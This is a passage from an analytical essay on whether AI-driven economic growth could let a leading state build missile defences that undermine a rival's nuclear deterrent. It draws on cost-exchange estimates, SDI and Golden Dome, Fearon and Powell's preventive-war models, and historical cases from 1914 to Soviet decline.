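where the budget shares are the parts of output that the rival spends on missiles and the leader on defence. If the shares are equal and R is 10, the leader's economy must be ten times as large, which takes about 3.3 doublings beyond parity.

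Ten to one is a round number chosen for illustration. *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev, 2025) estimates the cost ratio for American interceptors on land and ships, assuming that the technology works and that the goal is to stop 90 per cent of the warheads. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) gives the details. If interceptors hit nine times out of ten and none were fired at decoys, the United States would have to spend 8 times as much as its attacker. If interceptors hit half the time and each missile carried five warheads and ten decoys, the ratio would average 70 to 1.

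Interceptors in orbit cost far more because they circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a launch to stop it. In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a fleet of 7,800 would cost $743 billion over 20 years. The fleet could engage only ten missiles launched at the same time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is $74 billion for each missile it could engage, about 1,800 times the $42 million that Moric allows for a missile and its silo.

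The table shows how many times larger than the rival's economy the leader's must be, with the number of doublings beyond parity in brackets.

| Cost-exchange ratio | Equal budget shares | Rival spends five times the leader's share | Leader spends five times the rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (land and sea, ideal) | 8 (3.0) | 40 (5.3) | 1.6 (0.7) |
| 10 (Pimpale's example) | 10 (3.3) | 50 (5.6) | 2 (1.0) |
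| 70 (land and sea, with decoys) | 70 (6.1) | 350 (8.5) | 14 (3.8) |
| 1,800 (orbit, one large salvo) | 1,800 (10.8) | 9,000 (13.1) | 360 (8.5) |

The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could already outspend Russia ten to one if both countries spent the same share of output. If Russia's economy did not grow, the US economy would need a little over two more doublings to reach 70 to one, and nearly seven to reach 1,800 to one. On the same assumption for China, it would need about five and a half doublings to reach 70 to one and about ten to reach 1,800 to one. The second column is probably the most realistic, because a government that feared for its survival would spend a larger share of its output than one that was only buying insurance.

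The leader would also have to counter the missiles its rival has already built. At Moric's prices, enough missiles to carry 6,000 warheads cost about $50 billion. If the leader had to spend $70 on defence to cancel each dollar of missiles, the total would be $3.5 trillion, or roughly six weeks of American output. That would be a huge expense today, but a modest one once the American economy had doubled three or four times.

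### How far AI could lower the cost

Pimpale expects AI to reverse the cost ratio between interceptors and missiles, perhaps by the mid-2030s. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. At that ratio of 0.1, the leader could afford enough interceptors to counter the rival's missiles even with an economy a tenth the size of the rival's.

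Pimpale predicts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million and the ratio to one to one. His evidence supports a smaller fall. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and office work make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

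Cheaper engineering can't close the cost gap between interceptors in orbit and the missiles they target. The satellites needed to stop a $42 million missile would cost as much as the missile only if each cost about $12,000, instead of CBO's figure of $22 million. At the launch price CBO assumes, $12,000 would pay to put 25 kilograms into orbit.

The rival's costs matter just as much. If AI made missiles and interceptors cheaper by the same factor, the ratio of their costs would not change, so a rival with good AI, such as China, would lose much less of its deterrent than Russia would. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued for defence on the grounds that computers, sensors and launches were getting cheaper, while missiles were a mature technology with little room to improve. Computers have become vastly cheaper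 since then, but Moric and Kadyshev still find that the attacker has an advantage of at least eight to one.

### Why buying interceptors does not guarantee a defence

It seems that a rich enough leader could stop nearly all of a rival's warheads by buying more interceptors. Suppose the rival launches 1,000 warheads and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target. If the leader fires one interceptor at each warhead, about 500 warheads get through. If it fires three at each, about 125 get through, and if it fires ten, only about one does.

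The calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others, but a decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the next nine. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has found a trick or software flaw that defeats the whole system, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 warheads arrive, however many interceptors the leader owns.

Testing can reduce doubt about whether a missile defence would work but cannot remove it, because no test can reproduce a nuclear attack by an enemy that hides its best countermeasures. The main American system against long-range missiles has hit its target in 56 per cent of tests, Moric reports, and those tests were scripted and used no missile with more than one warhead. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile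 defence over seven decades, and find that no system has been shown to be capable of stopping even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. The United States could afford many times the cost of outspending North Korea 70 to one, but it still cannot count on stopping North Korean missiles.

A leaky defence is much more useful to a country that strikes first. If a rival launched 1,000 warheads at a defence that stopped 90 per cent, 100 would land. If the leader had already destroyed 900 of them on the ground, the rival could launch only 100, and ten would land. The leader would also need only a tenth as many interceptors, so it could afford them 3.3 doublings sooner. A rival therefore has reason to fear even a defence that its owner knows is leaky. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also argues that defences need only stop the warheads that survive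 a first strike.

### How the Soviet Union read Star Wars

Soviet leaders reasoned this way. On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. He hoped to make nuclear missiles obsolete with lasers and interceptors, many of them in space. Moscow immediately accused him of trying to stop Soviet forces from retaliating after an American first strike. The United States was also modernising its nuclear missiles and about to place new ones in Europe, so the Soviet government saw all three programmes as a single effort to overturn the nuclear balance.

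In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of a Soviet official. A Soviet commission concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry pressed for a matching programme anyway, and in July 1985 the government approved two large collections of projects in missile defence and space weapons. Most of these projects already existed, and the industry used the need to match the American programme as an argument for funding them.

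In October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years, but the talks failed. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for that decade, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Reagan offered instead to stay for ten years in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Under this offer, research, development and testing would have continued as far as the treaty allowed, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*. Reagan had also offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, according to the Nuclear Museum.

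Two days later the Soviet leadership ordered faster work on countermeasures. Engineers proposed missiles that finished burning sooner, to give interceptors less time, and missiles that spun so that a laser could not heat one spot. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so that one target would become eight early in flight. Another project would have put satellite-killing interceptors on existing missiles in silos, perhaps a hundred of them. Podvig describes most of these measures as proven technology and relatively cheap. He finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy, which was already struggling.

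The Soviet Union's plans to counter SDI had a political effect even though it carried out almost none of them. Once Soviet leaders were confident that they could defeat an American shield, they stopped making limits on SDI a condition for other agreements, and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. A rival can tolerate a missile defence programme if it knows it can defeat it cheaply. An AI leader's rival might not have that confidence, because it could not predict what the leader's engineers would invent in the next five years.

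### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against missile attack from any country, including Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The general in charge of the programme, now called Golden Dome, says his version will cost $185 billion over ten years.

In September he described a narrower first aim. The programme is to combine existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a state such as North Korea or a surprise strike on American leaders, and to add newer technology by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Twelve companies have passed ground tests for orbital interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. Congress may not provide the extra $18 billion that Trump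 requested for next year, but the programme's deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that work is continuing on money already committed.

Russia and China already have enough missiles to overwhelm the system CBO priced. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that orbital defences would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. The number depends heavily on how long the target missile burns, so a rival could fit faster-burning engines to force the leader to deploy more interceptors.

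China and Russia are still adding to their forces. By mid-2025, China had built hundreds of new silos and tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit so it can approach from an unexpected direction. Russia was modernising its long-range missiles and developing new ways to get past defences. Much of this work began before Golden Dome, and Moric does not regard American defences as the only cause, but some of it is clearly a response to them. In 2004, after the United States had left the ABM Treaty, Russia tested a gliding warhead that the Soviet Union had begun developing as one of its responses to SDI.

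### Nuclear weapons that do not arrive by missile

James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a perfect missile shield would not end the danger. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean to strike a coastal city and might be able to wait on the seabed first. A rival could also hide bombs in remote orbits or smuggle small ones into the leader's cities. Fearon asks why nuclear devices could not get in if huge quantities of drugs do, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. He doubts that an AI could guarantee it had found every hidden weapon without something close to universal mind control.

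His argument is convincing as a reason for the leader not to invade. A government that had surrounded a rival's capital could never rule out a bomb hidden in one of its own harbours, and the fear of losing one or two cities would probably outweigh anything it could gain.

These weapons are much worse than missiles for everyday deterrence. Drug smugglers can lose some of their shipments and stay in business, but a state caught with one nuclear bomb in Chicago might be at war the same day. If each hidden bomb had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, a rival that planted ten would have about a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one. To deter the leader, the rival would also have to reveal that the bombs existed, and the leader would then start searching. Agents far from home would have to guard them for years without selling them, defecting or setting one off by mistake. Poseidon avoids most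 of these problems because it can stay on a Russian submarine until a crisis. However, it threatens only places near the coast, and a very rich leader could fill the approaches to its ports with sensors.

Ways of delivering nuclear weapons that bypass missile defence, such as smuggling, preserve enough of the rival's deterrent to make conquest reckless, but they are less useful to the rival in bargaining over space or trade. They could also end the leader's policy of leaving the rival alone. A leader worried about smuggled bombs would want to search the rival's ships and cargo and follow its submarines everywhere, and the rival would see these measures as preparation for an attack.

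### Fear of defences that do not exist yet

SDI never put a working weapon in orbit, but disagreement over it contributed to the failure of the Reykjavik talks. Pimpale expects the same pattern with AI. If governments came to believe that a leader's AI might one day defeat their deterrents, they would build more warheads, threaten the leader's satellites and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicated an attack. Each step would make an accidental war more likely, and a government could take all of them before the leader had built any new interceptors.

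A growing economy makes this fear reasonable. CBO's $1.2 trillion system would cost about two weeks of American output today. After seven doublings, it would cost less than three hours' worth. Building and launching it would take far longer, but the delay would shrink as the leader gained factories and rockets. A rival could use telescopes to count the interceptors in orbit and still not know how many more the leader could add within six months, because factories that make communications satellites could switch to making weapons.

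The leader could promise not to build defences. Pimpale thinks it would have no incentive to sign such a treaty, since only the weaker side would gain. That seems too strong, because the leader would also gain if the treaty stopped its rival from planting bombs or acting early. The harder problem is commitment, as it is with a promise to respect the rival's sovereignty. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but it let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002 because it wanted more defences than the treaty allowed. Russia still had thousands of warheads then. A rival that the leader had outgrown would be less able to punish a withdrawal, and six months might be long enough for the leader to build most of a shield. The leader could make its promise more credible by letting the rival inspect every rocket payload or by accepting a limit on its satellites in low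 orbit. Either measure would slow the expansion in space that the promise was meant to make acceptable.

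## Preventive war against growing powers, 1914 to 1964

An AI leader that could build a missile shield within months would find it hard to prove that it never will. Political scientists use this kind of commitment problem to explain preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. No government has yet faced an economy growing as fast as an AI leader's might. But several have discussed attacking a country that was growing stronger, and their reasons help show what kind of growth alarms a government enough to consider war.

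### Why a declining state might fight

War between rational governments is puzzling because it destroys lives and wealth that both sides could save by agreeing in advance on roughly what the fighting would decide. James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such a deal has to last. If one side is getting stronger, it will later be able to demand better terms, and nobody can force it to keep the old ones. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

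His model reduces to four quantities. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region.

- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now. The winner gets everything from then on.
- Δ is how far that chance falls if the state waits a year. It then stays at p − Δ.
- δ is what a benefit next year is worth today, as a fraction of the same benefit this year. Receiving 1 every year forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ).
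- c is the one-off cost of war to the declining state, in years' worth of everything in dispute.

Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c. If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state offers only just enough to make war not worth starting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c]

The declining state prefers war when fighting is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

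δΔ/(1 − δ) > (1 − p) + (1 − δ)c

The left-hand side is the value of the bargaining power the declining state would lose by waiting. On the right, 1 − p is the most the rising state can add this year to what the declining state would expect from war, and (1 − δ)c is what the declining state saves by delaying the cost of war. That cost matters surprisingly little here, because a state that avoids war now has to give up nearly as much later to keep avoiding it.

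That result depends on the strong assumption that the rising state can later hold the declining one to exactly what it would get from war. A declining state that could bargain for more would have less reason to fight. The assumption also fails when war is so damaging that the declining state would be better off giving up everything in dispute, which it can always do and which leaves it with zero. The table includes this option and assumes an even chance of winning now and a δ of 0.9, which makes everything in dispute worth 10 in the long run.

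| Cost of war (c) | Fall in the chance of winning (Δ) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 2 | 20 points | 3 | 1.9 | Fight |
| 5 | 20 points | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 5 | 50 points | 0 | 1 | Wait |

When war costs 2, the declining state should fight if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 8 percentage points. When war costs 5, no fall is large enough to justify fighting. The simple inequality wrongly implies that the state should fight in the last two rows, because it leaves out the option of giving everything up.

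The speed of decline matters as well as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides gain from avoiding war. If the same shift happens in small steps, the rising state can compensate the declining one at each step. When states are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, bargaining breaks down if Δ > d/(1 − d), where Δ is the drop in the declining state's chance of winning a war. A war that destroys a tenth is therefore worth fighting to prevent a sudden drop of more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, the condition can never hold.

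Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how fighting solves the commitment problem. In his model, Fearon assumes that the winner gets its way forever. A real war might leave the rising state damaged but still growing, in which case the declining state would have suffered the losses of war and only delayed its rival's rise.

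### Germany in 1914

In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to take a hard line with Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, and within weeks most of Europe was at war. German leaders had worried about Russia for years. It had three times Germany's population and forty times its land. With French loans, it was building railways towards the German border and enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917.

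The head of the German army, Helmuth von Moltke, told his Austrian counterpart in May 1914 that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower and that waiting would reduce their chances. According to *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, he repeated the argument to the German foreign minister a few weeks later and said he saw no alternative to a preventive war. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* lists earlier proposals for preventive war by German generals in 1875, 1887 and 1905, all of which the political leadership turned down. By 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, shared the army's pessimism. According to his secretary's diary, he said on 6 July that "the future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows". After the war had started, he conceded that it had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the army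 had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years.

Fearon uses the case to show why Russia and Austria-Hungary could not make a deal. Russia might have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia had a stronger army, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, which Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with. Both governments could foresee this, so the promise was not worth proposing.

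Historians disagree about how much fear of decline mattered, and *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out several positions. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany deliberately brought about a general war. Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary during a similar Balkan crisis in the winter of 1912–13, because its own military preparations were unfinished, but in 1914 it encouraged Austria-Hungary instead. It then declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight the Russian army in earnest, and Copeland thinks it did so to prevent a last-minute settlement. When the Kaiser tried to halt the attack on France that day, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

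The historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that preventive thinking influenced German policy but believes that Germany hoped for a local war against Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger one. He also points to French generals who thought it better to fight soon. Copeland replies that the French wanted to fight with Russia beside them because they believed Germany had already made war inevitable. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war at all. Stephen Schuker does not dispute that German leaders were afraid but considers the fear unreasonable, since they had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed.

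Moltke's remark is weaker evidence than Copeland suggests. Moltke made it after mobilisation had begun, when he feared that a change of plan would throw the army into disarray, so it reveals little about what Bethmann wanted in early July. Fearon's more cautious conclusion is that fear of Russia made Berlin much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. Even that would be worrying for an AI leader, because a rival that never decided on war might still, in a crisis, take risks it would once have avoided.

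Copeland argues more broadly in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a state is most dangerous when it has great military power but a weaker economic base than its rival, because it expects its decline to be deep and hard to reverse. Germany was militarily strong in 1914 but could not match Russia's potential. A nuclear power would fit this description even better if its arsenal were at its peak while an AI leader's economy outgrew its own.

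Germany had an alternative to war in 1914. It was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, and Ferguson thinks it could and should have spent more, but domestic politics stood in the way. A nuclear-armed rival could respond to decline more easily, because a few hundred extra missiles cost far less than the millions of trained soldiers Germany needed.

### Britain and the rise of the United States

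Britain reacted differently to being overtaken. The American economy passed Britain's in the late nineteenth century and was more than twice its size by 1913. Britain had the world's strongest navy for most of this period and a large colony, Canada, on the American border, but it gave way in one dispute after another. It accepted American demands for arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana in 1896, gave up its right to a share in any canal across Central America in 1901, and lost most of a dispute over the Alaskan border in 1903.

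Fearon's condition helps explain this restraint. Canada was already hard to defend, so Britain had a poor chance of winning a land war in North America and little to gain by fighting early. American demands concerned places that mattered less to Britain than its own coast and its route to India. The United States had a small army on the far side of an ocean, while Germany, much closer, was building a large fleet. Giving up influence in the Caribbean allowed the Royal Navy to concentrate on Germany, the greater danger.

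The United States overtook Britain economically over decades, which gave Britain time to adjust, and the two countries shared a language and many political ideas. An AI leader and its rival might have neither advantage. Still, the case shows that a great power does not always fight a country that outgrows it. Britain lost its economic lead but could still defend itself, whereas German leaders in 1914 believed that they would soon be unable to defend Germany.

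### American debates about attacking the Soviet Union

The United States, the richest country in the world, was the next to discuss preventive war seriously. American leaders knew that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would end. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy that appeared to threaten an air attack became widespread, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal.

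The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those outside government who took up the idea. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war to force the Soviet Union into a world government. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues instead that he wanted to prevent war by threatening it if the Soviet Union refused to cooperate. The difference between these positions would have mattered less if Moscow had refused, because whoever made the threat would then have had to carry it out or back down.

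After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some American officials publicly argued for war. In 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should consider starting "a war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union if ordered to. Time's *Background For War* reported that President Truman had muffled official discussion of the subject but that ordinary Americans were still talking about it.

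The government also considered preventive war in secret. *NSC 68*, a 1950 policy paper of the National Security Council, listed war as one of four possible courses, along with continuing existing policy, isolation and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It warned that American military strength was declining relative to the Soviet Union's, even though the West's economic and military potential was "far superior". It said an atomic attack could deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war, but American and allied forces would have to fight delaying actions while they built up their strength. The paper favoured the build-up, which would use the larger Western economy to reverse the military decline without a war.

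In 1953, his first year as president, Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of permanently keeping enough force to deter a Soviet attack might drive the country to war or dictatorship. The country might then have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. Powell treats this cost as a separate motive for war. A state that can deter its rival indefinitely may still prefer to fight if years of defending itself would cost more than a war. By the end of 1954, however, Eisenhower's administration had explicitly rejected preventive war in its basic security policy.

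Fearon's condition would have suggested war, at least before 1949. The Soviet Union could not bomb American cities, so a war would have done the United States much less damage than a later one, and American leaders expected their advantage to shrink. *Historical Trends on Preemption* says that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason they held back. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who expected Stalin to take fewer risks than Hitler had. The Soviet army could also have occupied much of Western Europe. An AI leader might hope for similar moral restraint from its rival, but it could not count on it.

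The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in output and expected to stay ahead, and nobody in this debate gave Soviet economic growth as a reason for war. American leaders feared Soviet bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, which a much poorer country could build. A country leading in AI could have the same fear, and might be tempted to attack a poor rival before that rival deployed a new weapon.

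### American debates about attacking China's nuclear programme

China was far weaker than the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and was recovering from a catastrophic famine. American officials still considered it aggressive. It had attacked India in 1962, threatened to invade Taiwan and supported North Vietnam. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations both considered military action when they learned that China was close to building a nuclear bomb.

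Officials at a White House meeting in June 1963 discussed how China related to the coming nuclear test ban talks. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded a reference to an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. The government later deleted the reference from its published history, but the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recovered the passage from Seaborg's journal.

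The planning went further in 1964, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied attacks that included the use of American nuclear weapons and the CIA planned covert action against the Chinese test site. President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it was not interested.

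*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) recounts that Robert Johnson, an official on the State Department's policy planning staff, argued in two studies that drastic action was unnecessary because a Chinese bomb would not significantly change the military balance in Asia. In April 1964, Walt Rostow, who headed the staff, sent Bundy a paper by Johnson on direct action. In his covering memo, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), Rostow described the paper as the broad consensus of a group that included the CIA and the Joint Chiefs.

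In Fearon's terms, Johnson was arguing that Δ was small. Analysts at RAND and in the State Department's intelligence bureau supported him because they expected China to stay cautious for fear of American retaliation. Documents from the National Security Archive show that analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses saw a greater risk that China would escalate a conflict to nuclear war. By 15 September the president's advisers had provisionally ruled out a strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

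Johnson was right that the United States could live with a nuclear China, so a strike in 1964 would have been a war to prevent something tolerable, much as Schuker believes Germany's was in 1914. Governments that expect to decline have to act on forecasts, which are often too gloomy. The debate in Washington lasted more than a year, which gave the sceptics time to make their case. A rival facing a very fast AI leader might have less time for such a debate.

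### How a secure deterrent changes the calculation

None of the states that a government considered attacking in these cases could have reliably destroyed the attacker's cities when the debate began, but an AI leader could reliably destroy the cities of a rival that attacked it. The rival would lose far more than 5 in the table in a nuclear war, so fighting would be worse than giving up any disputed region or resource entirely. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war believed that nuclear dominance was achievable or safe, even though the United States often had the larger arsenal.

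A secure second-strike capability also changes Δ. In 1914, Russian factories, railways and recruits would have reduced Germany's chance of winning. If Winter-Levy is right that a nuclear state's ability to resist no longer depends on its wealth, the AI leader's output could grow from ten to a thousand times the rival's while Δ stayed close to zero.

Growth alone therefore gives a nuclear state much less reason to fight than it gave Germany. There are two main exceptions. First, if the leader used its wealth to build defences that could stop the rival's missiles, Δ could jump within a few years, and large, rapid jumps are dangerous under Powell's condition. Second, the leader could threaten something the rival values almost as much as survival. Because c is measured in years' worth of what is in dispute, a war whose damage would far outweigh a share of the Moon might not seem worse than losing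 national independence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence, where each side might believe that its independence was at stake.

The prospect of heavy losses discourages brinkmanship less than it discourages preventive war. If a war would bring losses equal to 100 years' worth of what is in dispute, a 1 per cent risk of war is an expected loss of only one year's worth. A rival might accept that risk to improve its bargaining position while it still had one.

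### Leaders who fear for their status or their own survival

In Fearon's account, a declining state loses only when the rising state makes demands, so a promise to make none would remove the problem if anyone could enforce it. A government that cares about rank loses even if the promise is kept, because the other country's growth lowers its rank. To regain that rank by war, it would have to destroy much of the leader's economy while preserving its own, and the leader's nuclear retaliation would almost certainly prevent that. Status is therefore a poor reason to start a nuclear war, though it may be a good reason to build more weapons, refuse cooperation or obstruct the leader's projects.

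Rulers who fear losing power are more dangerous, because they may gain from a war that is terrible for their country. In Powell's model, the group in power fights if victory would raise its chance of staying in power by enough. Suppose the group gets nothing if it loses power, has an even chance of winning the war, and would have a 90 per cent chance of staying in power if it won. If the war destroyed a fifth of the resources in dispute, the group would prefer war to any settlement the other side would accept, provided its chance of staying in power in peacetime was below 60 per cent. If the war destroyed nine tenths, that threshold would fall to about 5 per cent, and if the group also had only a one in ten chance of winning, it would fall to about 1 per cent.

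These numbers suggest that nuclear weapons deter most insecure governments too, provided that leaders weigh the costs carefully. Trachtenberg and Copeland reject the older theory that Germany's rulers went to war to suppress socialism at home. Bethmann expected war to have the opposite effect. On 6 July 1914 he told his secretary that it would overturn everything that existed, whoever won, yet he continued to support the policy that led to it. He was right about his own government, which fell to a revolution in November 1918. Nuclear war would be faster and its results more certain, which ought to make leaders more careful. But Bethmann feared Russia's growth enough to risk a war he expected to be a disaster.

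## The Soviet Union's relative economic decline

The Soviet Union spent its last two decades falling further behind the United States, yet it gave up its position in Europe without a fight, even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. This is the closest case to a nuclear superpower accepting that its rival had outgrown it. German leaders, by contrast, risked war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to outgrow them. Soviet leaders were alarmed at first. In the early 1980s, their spies searched the West for signs of an American nuclear attack, and the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer model to score how far the country had fallen behind.

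### How far the Soviet Union fell behind

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output was 44 per cent of American output in 1970, 40 per cent in 1980, 38 per cent in 1985 and 32 per cent in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up. The CIA's estimates were higher. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg 2014) cites one in which Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of the American level in 1970, and the agency still put it at about half in 1989. The Soviet economy grew for nearly all of this period, but more and more slowly. American estimates put its growth at over 4 per cent a year between 1960 and 1975 and a little over 2 per cent from then until 1986.

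Nobody knows the true figures for Soviet output. The CIA compared the Soviet and American economies by estimating how many roubles it took to buy what a dollar bought in the United States. But planners set Soviet prices, so a high price did not mean that anyone wanted the goods. *The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, reports that Henry Rowen, a senior intelligence official in the early 1980s, pointed out that shoddy goods nobody bought still counted as output. The economist Anders Åslund criticised the CIA's finding that the Soviet economy grew by nearly 2 per cent a year between 1980 and 1985, and *The Tyrannical Numbers*, a CIA monograph, tries to answer his criticism. Some critics put Soviet output at a third of the American level or less. If they were right about earlier years too, the gap was wider than the CIA believed, but it did not necessarily grow any faster.

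After the Soviet collapse, newspapers accused the CIA of missing the Soviet economy's decline. The CIA replied that it had described the economy's problems in public reports every year since 1975. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), Trachtenberg finds that both American specialists and Soviet leaders had understood the problem since the late 1960s. If so, the Soviet leadership had almost twenty years to get used to the decline before Mikhail Gorbachev changed course.

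The Soviet Union had a smaller economy than the United States but more expensive armed forces. The CIA estimated that Soviet military programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, while the United States spent $204 billion. The Soviet military took about 14 per cent of the country's output, twice the American share. In 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, the Soviet defence minister still claimed that the share was 3 per cent. Gorbachev admitted to 9 per cent, American intelligence agencies estimated 15 to 17, and the Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group, estimated 23 to 25.

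The CIA thought the military's share of the Soviet economy had barely changed since 1965, so military spending does not by itself explain why growth slowed. But slower growth made the burden harder to bear. If the United States had raised its military spending by 5 per cent a year, the Soviet Union, with its economy growing at 2 per cent, could have kept pace only by raising the military's share from 14 per cent to about 19 per cent within ten years.

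### What Soviet leaders knew and said

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, worried more about technology than about output. In March 1983, days after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ogarkov told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two. He said that modern weapons depended on computers, and that American children played with computers while some offices in his Defence Ministry had none. The Soviet government could not let ordinary people have computers, he added, for reasons he assumed Gelb understood. He thought the country would never catch up without an economic revolution and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. Gelb did not publish the conversation until 1992.

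In public, Ogarkov compared the United States to Nazi Germany and called for moving the economy towards a war footing. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph published by the CIA, Fischer (1997) finds the contrast with Ogarkov's private diagnosis striking. That diagnosis pointed towards reform, but as long as reform was impossible, Ogarkov could use the same technology gap to argue for more weapons.

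Other senior officials were just as gloomy. In early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Ten years earlier the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had boasted that nobody could settle any significant question in the world without the Soviet Union. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the directorate, told KGB officers in February 1981 that bad harvests, bad planning and a lack of discipline were to blame for the poor state of the economy. By the time Yuri Andropov, who had headed the KGB, became the country's leader in November 1982, his advisers had persuaded him that it would keep falling behind in science and economic power.

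### Why they chose to retreat

Gorbachev took over in March 1985. In the next six years he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, withdrew the army from Afghanistan, announced a cut of half a million troops, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and accepted a united Germany in NATO. Scholars disagree about how much of this was a response to economic decline.

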